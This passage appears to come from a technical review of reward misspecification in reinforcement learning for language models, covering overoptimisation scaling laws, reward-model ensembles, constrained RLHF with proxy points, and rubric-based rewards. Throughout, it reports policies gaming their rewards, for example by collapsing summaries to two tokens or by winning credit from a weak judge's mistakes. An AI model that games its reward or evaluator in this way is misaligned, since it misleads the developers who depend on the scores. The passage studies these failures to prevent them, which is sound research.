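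In one summarisation test, the reward was a classifier's estimate of whether a summary was faithful to several news articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens. After the policy was trained on this reward, more than 90 per cent of its summaries had two tokens or fewer. Summaries this short contain almost no claims that could be false, and the classifier had not been trained on any examples that would have led it to reject them.

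The learned metric BLEURT had a similar gap in its training data. Only 0.02 per cent of the translations in that data were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40 per cent of their three-word runs were repeats. When Pang and colleagues used BLEURT as a reward for German–English translation, highly repetitive translations of long source sentences averaged 42.7 on BLEURT, compared with 42.3 for those with little repetition. The reward therefore did not penalise repetition, which increased as training went on. Even a large KL penalty did not remove it.

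### The omitted-qualities theorem

A reward can also fail because it leaves something out, even if every component is accurate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, under certain assumptions, for a general model of a person who gives a machine an incomplete goal.

- The person cares about L attributes of the world, and an increase in any of them makes the person better off.
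- The attributes compete for limited resources. Once those are used up, raising one attribute requires lowering another.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The machine's goal depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.
- The machine optimises completely, which means that it brings its goal as close to the highest possible value as it can.

By the first theorem, if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

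This may still leave the person better off, since the gains may outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for ruling that out. Moving far enough in any direction must always lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level the person might name. Complete optimisation then leaves the person below any chosen level of well-being, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition holds, for example, when gains from each attribute shrink towards nothing relative to their cost, given some further technical assumptions.

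Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. Total value rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the system optimised.

A simple example applies the same constraint to stories. Let the four qualities be relevance, coherence, expressiveness and narrative arc, each with a minimum of 0, and let the reward include only the first three. The policy starts at 3 on all four. Suppose it first improves the rewarded qualities while its score on the arc stays the same, and lowers its score on the arc only after reaching the limit.

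| Stage | Each rewarded quality | Narrative arc | Reward | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Limit reached | 5.5 | 3.0 | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| Reward at its maximum | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

As the reward rose by its last 0.8 points, the narrative arc score fell by 3 points. The final story is still better than the first, because the policy began far below the limit and the arc score could not fall below 0. An incomplete reward can therefore improve stories overall while making them worse in one respect.

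Some of the assumptions fit text generation well. In a fifty-word story, naming objects leaves fewer words for building up to an ending. When Baidu's advertising system added a reward for predicted conversion, diversity and semantic quality both fell. But qualities don't always compete. Naming the bride in each sentence can make a wedding story both more relevant and more coherent.

The theorem's assumption that more is always better fits text generation less well. A story can name too many objects or vary its wording too much, so even the qualities included in the reward can do harm at high levels. The theorem also assumes that the machine's goal depends on the true values of the included attributes, but a text reward measures them with error. Both assumptions are more favorable than the conditions of real training.

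The theorem assumes more optimisation than text generators usually undergo. Training stops after a limited number of steps, and a KL penalty or likelihood loss usually limits how far the policy moves. The harm from a bad story is also limited, so the prediction of unlimited loss doesn't apply literally. For text, the theorem is best read as showing which way training pushes the qualities the reward omits, once they compete with the reward.

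Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes can prevent the loss. One is to keep the omitted attributes at their starting values. A KL penalty does this only roughly, because it restricts all changes to the text, not just harmful ones. The other is to update the goal regularly so that it covers the attributes that matter most at that point. This works if the machine moves slowly enough between updates and doesn't waste resources.

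A reward can cover the right qualities but get their relative importance wrong, which *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls "misweighting". A composite reward can easily have this fault, especially when the spread of the scores changes the effective weights.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Finding out when higher rewards begin to do harm requires judging text at many stages of training, which is expensive with people. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and used the gold model to score the results.

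They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

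best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·log d)

α describes the initial gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the proxy. R is 0 for the starting model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2 and returns to 0 at d = 4. The best-of-n divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers.

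Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores and less decline, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, though the researchers compared only two sizes. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

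Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to texts outside the range of the proxy's training data, because independent, normally distributed errors cannot make quality fall as the score rises. Their experiment did not test that explanation separately. It also treated the gold model's scores as true quality, so it did not measure any difference between the gold model's preferences and readers'.

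*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences replacing the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far it pays to optimise with a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

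√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks harm. More data raises this limit very slowly. If the gain followed √(log M) exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would multiply it by only 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact curve. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and left training a policy and using human preferences to future work.

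### Why more scores help only so much

Averaging several scores seems a natural defence, since a text that fools one may not fool the others. How well this works depends on whether the scores make the same mistakes. Suppose n scores all measure the same quality, each with error variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation c. The variance of the summed errors is n·s² from the individual errors plus n(n − 1)·c·s² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

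s² · (c + (1 − c)/n).

The table shows this variance as a multiple of s².

| Number of scores | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.925 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Averaging several scores does not remove the error they share. If each score's error has variance s² and the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging four scores reduces the variance only to 0.625 s², and no number of scores can bring it below 0.5 s². Overlap metrics share a great deal of error because they all rely on the same references.

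Optimisation then selects for texts with a large shared error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that when a system picks the highest-scoring of K texts, the average of its scores overstates that text's quality by at most about √(2·v·log K), where v is the error variance of the average. For a single score with error variance s² = 1 and 100 texts, the limit is 3.0. Averaging four such scores with an error correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 2.4, but searching about 1,600 texts brings it back to 3.0. If the four scores had independent errors, it would take 100 million texts to reach 3.0.

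Agreement among the scores can't show that they are right. If every score overrates sentimental endings by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if such endings were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal such a shared error. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as readers' judgements, or further assumptions about the errors.

Language-model judges share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another, and took the majority choice of 100 people as the correct label. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of this kind could not raise that figure above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of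 the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

Unlike judging a story, that task has a fixed set of answers, but Kohli also found about two effective votes on a test of preferences between answers. On the same test, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies. Adding five less accurate open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Adding different kinds of judges therefore helps more than adding more of the same kind, although the most independent panel was not always the most accurate.

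The calculation applies when several scores measure the same quality. Adding a component for a quality the reward doesn't yet measure lowers the policy's reward when it sacrifices that quality. In the four-quality example, even a noisy score for narrative arc would help, but a second relevance score would not.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested groups of five reward models in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. The models in each group were trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. In some tests, a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus the variance multiplied by a weight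 λ.

An invented example shows the difference. One answer scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and another scores 1.8 from all five models.

| Rule | One model overrates the answer | All five models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Mean − 0.5 · variance | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Only the mean gives a higher score to the answer that a single model overrates. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score declined with the mean when labels were noisy, but it did not decline with the other two rules. All three ended with higher gold scores than single reward models, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

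With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which limited the gold score considerably. Going from three models to four helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

An ensemble of reward models still makes the errors that all its members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They used reward models to choose among sampled summaries of Reddit posts. According to a larger reward model, the chosen summary was better than the starting model's 85.3 per cent of the time, on average, with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with five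 models that shared pretraining, and 90 per cent with five pretrained separately.

Even these more varied ensembles rewarded some faults. After training with one, an assistant gave about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the posts. Summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement would not have stopped them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that once a policy moves far from the training data, all the reward models extend the same patterns in the same wrong way.

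New human judgements of the policy's latest texts can correct such errors, and Pang and colleagues consider this effective where researchers can afford it. Retraining is less certain to work when the judgements come from another model. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

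A reward model can also learn to score cautiously on its own. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly used a reward model to select the summaries it scored highest from a sampled set, then trained it to score those summaries lower relative to ordinary ones while still predicting the human preferences in its data. A summary therefore keeps a high score only if the data support it. When the adjusted model chose among sampled summaries, its choices beat human-written ones 39.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.0 per cent before the adjustment.

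Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on this reward with PPO and no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the starting model but still roughly matched or beat the best existing methods. Moving far from the starting model is therefore harmful when it leads the policy to produce texts that the reward overrates, but not in itself.

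## Stopping each component before it misleads

Training on an imperfect reward often improves the text at first and then makes it worse. In a composite reward, each component may start to mislead at a different value, so no single stopping time suits them all. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) raised each component only as far as its proxy point, the value beyond which raising it lowers true quality. Their best methods scored higher on an automatic evaluation than training on a fixed weighted sum did. Neither they nor the later studies described here had people judge the text.

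### The dialogue task and its two scores

Moskovitz and colleagues believe they were the first to study overoptimisation in composite rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a set of transcribed human conversations. The model read part of a conversation and wrote the next reply. The reward had two components, both of which compared this reply with the one in the transcript.

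- **METEOR** compared the wording of the two replies.
- **Intent** compared their purpose. A classifier sorted each reply into a category such as informing, asking or directing. The policy's reply got 1 if its category matched the reference's and 0 otherwise, so an average of 0.48 means that 48 per cent of replies matched.

The two scores can disagree. In one conversation, New York University has rejected a speaker, and the reference reply is "I am really sorry to hear that." The reply "What a shame" serves the same purpose but shares no words with the reference, while "Are you really sorry to hear that?" shares most of its words but is a question.

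The researchers built an evaluation score from six other automatic metrics instead of collecting human ratings. Three measured overlap with the reference: BLEU, a standardised version of BLEU, and ROUGE-2. The other three measured variety: unique three-word sequences, vocabulary size, and the length of the longest reply. They rescaled each metric to between 0 and 1, averaged each group of three, and then averaged the two results. The two versions of BLEU therefore make up a third of the score.

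They chose these metrics so that the evaluation score would eventually fall when they trained on METEOR or intent, and they say they did not aim to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore only test whether a method finds proxy points and makes good use of them when they exist, not how common they are.

### Locating the proxy points

The search had four steps.

1. Train on METEOR alone and on intent alone, without a KL penalty. There were ten runs in all.
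2. Record METEOR, intent and the evaluation score throughout each run.
3. Fit a surface that predicts the evaluation score from the other two. The researchers used a polynomial of degree 10.
4. Ignore the regions with little data and take the highest point of the rest.

In both kinds of run, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the trained component increased. The fitted surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the two peaks found separately. This joint peak is an estimate, and the runs may not have reached it. A degree-10 polynomial in two variables has 66 coefficients, so it can also fit noise. Moskovitz and colleagues call the procedure purely heuristic.

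They attribute the difference between the joint and separate points to correlation between the components. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that true quality is

q = (6x − x²) + (6y − y²),

where x and y are the two component scores. Quality is highest when both are 3. Now suppose that training on x alone also raises y, but only half as fast, so that y = x/2. Quality along this run is 9x − 1.25x², which peaks at x = 3.6. Beyond x = 3, the increase in x is already doing harm, but the improvement in y hides it for a while. Training on y alone would give 3.6 for y in the same way. Using both separate peaks as targets would then push both components too far.

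The joint and separate points can also differ if the best value of one component depends on the value of the other. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

### How a threshold becomes a changing weight

Let v1 and v2 be the policy's average METEOR and intent scores, and let θ1 and θ2 be their proxy points. Let v0 be minus the KL divergence from the starting model, which is highest when the policy has not changed at all. One way to write the goal is

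maximise v0, subject to v1 ≥ θ1 and v2 ≥ θ2.

This asks for the smallest change to the starting model that brings both scores up to their proxy points. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the constraints to the objective, each multiplied by a number μ ≥ 0 called a Lagrange multiplier:

L = v0 + μ1·(v1 − θ1) + μ2·(v2 − θ2).

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts the multipliers to lower it. If METEOR is below its threshold, v1 − θ1 is negative, so increasing μ1 lowers L, and μ1 keeps growing until METEOR reaches the threshold. If METEOR is above the threshold, L is lowest when μ1 is zero, and a zero multiplier removes METEOR from the objective.

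The slope of L with respect to μ1 is v1 − θ1. A downhill step of size η therefore gives

new μ1 = μ1 + η·(θ1 − v1), but never less than 0.

During a policy update, μ1·θ1 and μ2·θ2 are constants, so they don't affect which texts gain probability. The policy therefore maximises v0 + μ1·v1 + μ2·v2, an ordinary weighted sum except that the weights change during training. With a METEOR threshold of 0.23, a starting multiplier of 0.5 and η = 10, three updates might go as follows.

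| Average METEOR | Distance below threshold | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 0.22 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.9 |

AW-GRPO's weights depend on how fast a score is rising, but these weights depend on its distance from a target, as do those in Alibaba's system for suggesting image edits. Many PPO systems already adjust the KL penalty this way, increasing it when the divergence exceeds a limit and reducing it otherwise.

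Unbounded multipliers made training unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues converted them into two weights between 0 and 1, w1 and w2. Closeness to the starting model was weighted by 2 − w1 − w2. When both scores are far below their thresholds, w1 and w2 approach 1 and closeness has almost no weight. Once the scores reach their thresholds, w1 and w2 can fall and the policy moves back towards the starting model.

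### Reach at least, stay below or hit exactly

The researchers compared ordinary PPO with four ways of using the proxy points.

| Method | What it maximises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fixed weighted sum of METEOR and intent | KL divergence below a limit |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of both scores to their proxy points, with fixed weights | None |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Both scores reach at least their proxy points |
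| All-PPO | Fixed weighted sum of METEOR and intent | Both scores stay below their proxy points, and KL divergence stays below a limit |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Both scores hit their proxy points exactly |

The first version of the paper's table left out All-PPO's KL limit, which Moskovitz and colleagues added in the version published in 2024.

μ-PPO stops rewarding a component that has passed its threshold, but nothing pushes the score back down. It can keep rising because of changes that training makes for the other component. ξ-PPO prevents this by allowing negative weights, from −1 to 1, so that a score above its proxy point counts against the text. All-PPO has a different difficulty. Its objective pushes both scores up while its limits push them down, and near the threshold the two work against each other.

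### Results on the evaluation score

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison with PPO was reasonably fair, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose PPO's fixed weights from ten preliminary runs, the same number that they had used to find the proxy points.

The methods mostly stayed within their limits. ξ-PPO approximately hit both proxy points, and All-PPO stayed below them. μ-PPO reached both but overshot the one for intent, which may explain why it performed slightly worse than ξ-PPO. All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. In one of its runs, the multipliers and both scores swung widely. Averaging over several runs can hide such swings.

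Further tests examined the length of training and the choice of thresholds.

- **Longer training.** The researchers trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times the usual 128,000 steps, and ξ-PPO's evaluation score was more stable. PPO's weights had been tuned for the shorter run, and a fixed sum keeps rewarding higher scores however high they already are.
- **Lower thresholds.** With thresholds 10 per cent lower (about 0.21 for METEOR and 0.43 for intent), ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score.
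- **Higher thresholds.** With thresholds 10 per cent higher (about 0.25 and 0.53), training ignored closeness to the starting model and pushed both components past the point where they were useful. The evaluation score was lower again.
- **Separate proxy points.** Thresholds taken from the two separate peaks worked less well than the joint point.

The method needs fairly accurate thresholds. An error of 10 per cent was enough to reduce the evaluation score, and estimates from human ratings could easily be off by that much.

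### Searching for thresholds in a single run

Ten runs to find the thresholds would take a lot of compute for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them during training with Nelder–Mead, a search method that doesn't use gradients. With two components, it keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle on a graph of METEOR against intent. ξ-PPO trains the policy towards each pair, and the system measures the evaluation score there. The search then replaces the worst pair, usually by trying a point on the opposite side of the other two, and repeats. The triangle gradually moves towards higher evaluation scores and shrinks around a peak.

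Three rules saved time in the search. It started near the untrained model's scores, because random starting pairs included combinations that the policy could not reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. It dropped a pair after an eighth of the total training steps. If a new pair was close to an earlier one, it reused the earlier result.

The search took 256,000 steps and achieved a strong evaluation score, while ten preliminary runs and a final run of the usual length would take about 1.4 million steps. One search ended at a local peak of the fitted surface and another at the highest peak. The researchers warn that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so the search's first triangle may already have contained a reasonable pair of thresholds. They tried only two components, and a search over five or six could be much harder.

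### What the evaluation score leaves open

The study's main weakness is its definition of true quality. Half of the evaluation score measures overlap with the same reference that METEOR uses, and the other half rewards variety and length whether or not the reply makes sense. The results show that constraints can stop two automatic scores from rising in ways that lower six others, but not that the replies were better.

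The sample replies give little reason to assume so. PPO's reply to the speaker rejected by the university begins "What were you trying to hide", and ξ-PPO's is "What did you do?" Neither offers sympathy. ξ-PPO does better when a patient describes a sore throat and a headache, replying "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?", while PPO answers "You're always so busy." A few samples aren't enough to show which system is better, but GPT-2 was clearly weak at conversation under every method.

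If the evaluation score were the goal, the designer could train on it directly, since all six metrics are easy to compute. Proxy points are useful when measuring true quality is practical occasionally but not at every step. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest pausing training to collect human ratings or AI feedback. The ratings would have to be precise enough to locate a peak, and a language-model judge would add its own errors.

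Even with good ratings, the thresholds limit only the qualities that the reward includes. ξ-PPO protects other qualities only roughly, as a KL penalty does, by making the smallest overall change that meets its targets.

### The same score with different quality

A later test found a problem with the proxy point itself. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with several others, including ξ-PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, using learned reward models of three sizes and a larger one as the measure of true quality. ξ-PPO held the training reward near its threshold as intended, but the larger model's score kept changing. Training was also unstable, and answer length varied unpredictably.

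A threshold on an average score doesn't determine the quality of the texts, because very different sets of texts can have the same average. If the METEOR threshold is 0.23, a policy meets it when every reply scores 0.23. A policy also meets it when half its replies are stock phrases that score 0.40 and the other half are poor matches that score 0.06. The proxy point describes quality in the training runs used to find it, and a policy that reaches the same average in a different way may write better or worse text.

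Dai and colleagues instead tried to keep the policy to the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably. Their method, BSPO, trains the reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token in its own training data. During policy training, any token this model gives a probability below 0.0001 counts as unsupported and gets a very low value. Other tokens keep their normal values, so the policy can move far from the starting model as long as it produces text similar to the reward model's training data.

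In one set of comparisons, the reward model picked the better answer 75.9 per cent of the time when the answers contained only supported tokens, but 58.1 per cent when they contained unsupported ones. BSPO achieved the highest true-quality score with all three reward models. In a separate test, which used GPT-4o as the judge and left out ξ-PPO, BSPO's answers beat the starting model's 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.8 per cent for plain PPO.

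The comparison is evidence against relying on a proxy point alone, but it tested a single learned reward rather than a composite one. Dai and colleagues also changed how ξ-PPO limits its multipliers, because the original method responded too slowly in their shorter training runs. They leave extending BSPO to several rewards for future work.

### Thresholds as minimum standards

Other researchers have used Lagrange multipliers to protect a quality they want rather than cap a score they distrust. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They found that adding the components before normalising them interferes with the multipliers. GRPO divides the sum by its standard deviation, which changes whenever any multiplier changes, so strengthening one constraint also alters the influence of every other component. They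 avoid this by normalising each component first, as GDPO does, and then applying the multipliers.

One of their tests used school mathematics problems. The main reward favoured short answers, while the constraints set minimum rates for correct answers, correct format and whole-number results. The table gives the share of correct answers and then the average length in tokens.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
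|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% / 297 | 77.0% / 330 | 76.8% / 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, components added first | 64.0% / 247 | 75.1% / 335 | 73.1% / 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, components normalised first | 71.2% / 293 | 80.2% / 350 | 88.7% / 257 |
| Constrained PPO | 60.4% / 347 | 64.2% / 753 | 89.1% / 328 |

With the largest model, the constrained version with separate normalisation was 11.9 points more accurate than GDPO, but its responses were twice as long. Of the two constrained GRPO versions, the one that normalised first was 15.6 points more accurate, so the multipliers alone were not enough. Constrained PPO was slightly more accurate with the largest model but much less accurate with the smaller two. A program can check all of these qualities, so a minimum standard for them is much easier to set than a proxy point for a story's coherence.

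When two goals conflict, the threshold sets the trade-off that a weight would otherwise set. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) puts an upper limit on a learned measure of harmfulness. The multiplier, which weights the harmfulness penalty, rose while the policy exceeded the limit and fell once it was below. Loosening the limit raised learned helpfulness scores and lowered learned harmlessness scores. A threshold may be easier to interpret than a weight, but someone still has to choose it.

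### Making the final policy converge

All-PPO was unstable because training adjusts one set of numbers to raise L and another to lower it, and updating either set changes the best values for the other. Under suitable conditions, the average over all training steps approaches the solution, but the individual steps may keep circling it. The average is little help to developers, who release the policy from the end of training. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledged this weakness.

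Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the problem with an objective of the kind x·y, where x tries to raise it and y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.5, the updates are

new x = x + 0.5·y, new y = y − 0.5·x.

Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the first step leads to (1, −0.5) and the second to (0.75, −1). The squared distance from the solution grows from 1 to 1.25 and then 1.56, so the updates spiral outwards.

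To fix this, they predict the next update and correct for it in advance. In their experiment, the multiplier moves by twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If a score was 0.05 below its threshold at the last step and is 0.03 below it now, the multiplier moves as if the gap were 2 × 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.01. It therefore stops growing before the score overshoots.

Li, Ju and Shroff prove that this makes the final policy and multipliers converge to the solution if the policy can be any probability distribution over answers. For a neural network, they prove convergence to a region around the solution, and the region's size depends on the errors in the updates. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the starting model gives every answer some probability, and that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Constraints such as "reach at least" and "stay below" can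 meet this last condition, but an exact target cannot, so the theorem does not cover ξ-PPO, the best method in the dialogue experiment.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful while meeting a safety threshold, using large step sizes that they expected to destabilise the standard method. The corrected version met the threshold and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. Both scores came from the same models that supplied the training rewards, so the gain is mainly evidence of steadier optimisation.

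## Rubrics as composite rewards

A rubric reward is a composite reward whose components are written criteria. A list of criteria is written for each prompt, usually by another language model. A judge model decides which criteria a text meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The criteria can describe qualities that overlap metrics miss, such as an ending that resolves the story. But policies exploit this reward too, partly through the judge's mistakes and partly because a text can meet more of the criteria and still be worse.

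### From criteria to a number

Suppose the prompt asks for a story about five photos of a family at the beach. Here is an invented rubric for it, with a judge's verdicts on two stories.

| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names at least three things in the photos | 3 | yes | yes |
| Each event follows from an earlier one | 3 | yes | yes |
| The ending resolves a problem from the opening | 5 | yes | no |
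| Says how someone feels | 3 | no | yes |
| Describes a sound or a smell | 3 | no | yes |
| Uses a stock phrase such as "we had a great time" | −3 | no | no |

A negative weight marks a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward as

r = (weights of the good qualities present + weights of the faults avoided) / (sum of all the weights),

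ignoring minus signs. Story A gets (3 + 3 + 5 + 3)/20 = 0.70 and story B gets 15/20 = 0.75. This is an ordinary weighted sum with six components, each of which is 0 or 1. Real rubrics are often longer, and those in one medical collection average about 30 criteria.

Some other systems vary the formula by subtracting the faults and dividing by the positive weights alone. This gives the same GRPO advantages unless the system raises a negative score to zero. *Writer-R1* (2026) has the judge give each item a whole-number score, then divides the total by the maximum. If the judge's output is unusable, the text gets 0.4, so a story that would otherwise score lower could get a higher reward by causing the judge to fail.

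A rubric needs no reference text, and two stories with no phrase in common can both meet every criterion. The verdicts on each criterion also show a designer where a text failed. But texts often tie. After 600 training steps in one run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight sampled responses got full marks on 41.2 per cent of prompts, so the rubric could not rank them.

### A rubric for long stories

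Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, used a rubric to train a 9-billion-parameter model on stories of up to 4,000 words. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each sampled story on six strengths, including narrative arc, character depth and voice, and ten faults, including generic language, predictability and over-explanation. These scores are graded rather than yes or no:

s = strengths (0 to 100) − faults (0 to 151) + bonus (0 to 8) − extra penalty (0 to 8).

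The researchers added one of the faults, overwrought language, after models trained towards the strengths wrote purple prose. They also found that shorter stories scored too high, because the judge had fewer sentences to find faults in. They now multiply the reward by the square root of the story's length as a share of the requested length, with a minimum of 0.15, so a story a quarter of the requested length keeps half its reward. A gate withholds the quality score from badly malformed outputs, and separate penalties cover repetition, wrong length and empty text.

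Training cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge. In a blinded comparison, people preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's and rated them about as highly as those of a model three times the size. They most often praised atmosphere, voice and vivid scenes. The rubric may not account for all of the improvement, because training also raised the probability of a human-written story for each prompt.

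### Credit that the judge gives by mistake

A judge that scores every sampled text during training has to be cheap, and cheap judges make more mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured how much a model exploits those mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

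A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92 per cent of criteria in each field.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge accepted but had not accepted at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. If the newly accepted criteria have a total weight of 10, and those rejected by all three models have a total weight of 4, the rate is 40 per cent.

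| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight went to criteria that no panel model judged the answers to meet. The panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of their gain. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation.

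People checked the graders but not the final answers. On a separate set of answers, the panel's unanimous rejections scored about 80 out of 100 against experts' "fail" labels on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B and the individual panel models also scored about 80. GPT-OSS-120B's rate of 15 to 28 per cent may therefore partly reflect ordinary disagreement between equally good graders, but such disagreement can't explain why the weak judge's rate rises.

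The judges made three kinds of mistake. In 36 per cent of cases, a criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related point in place of the right one. For example, if a story rubric requires a brother and sister to make up after a quarrel, a judge making the second kind of mistake might accept an ending in which the family eats ice cream together, because that suggests the siblings have made up. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

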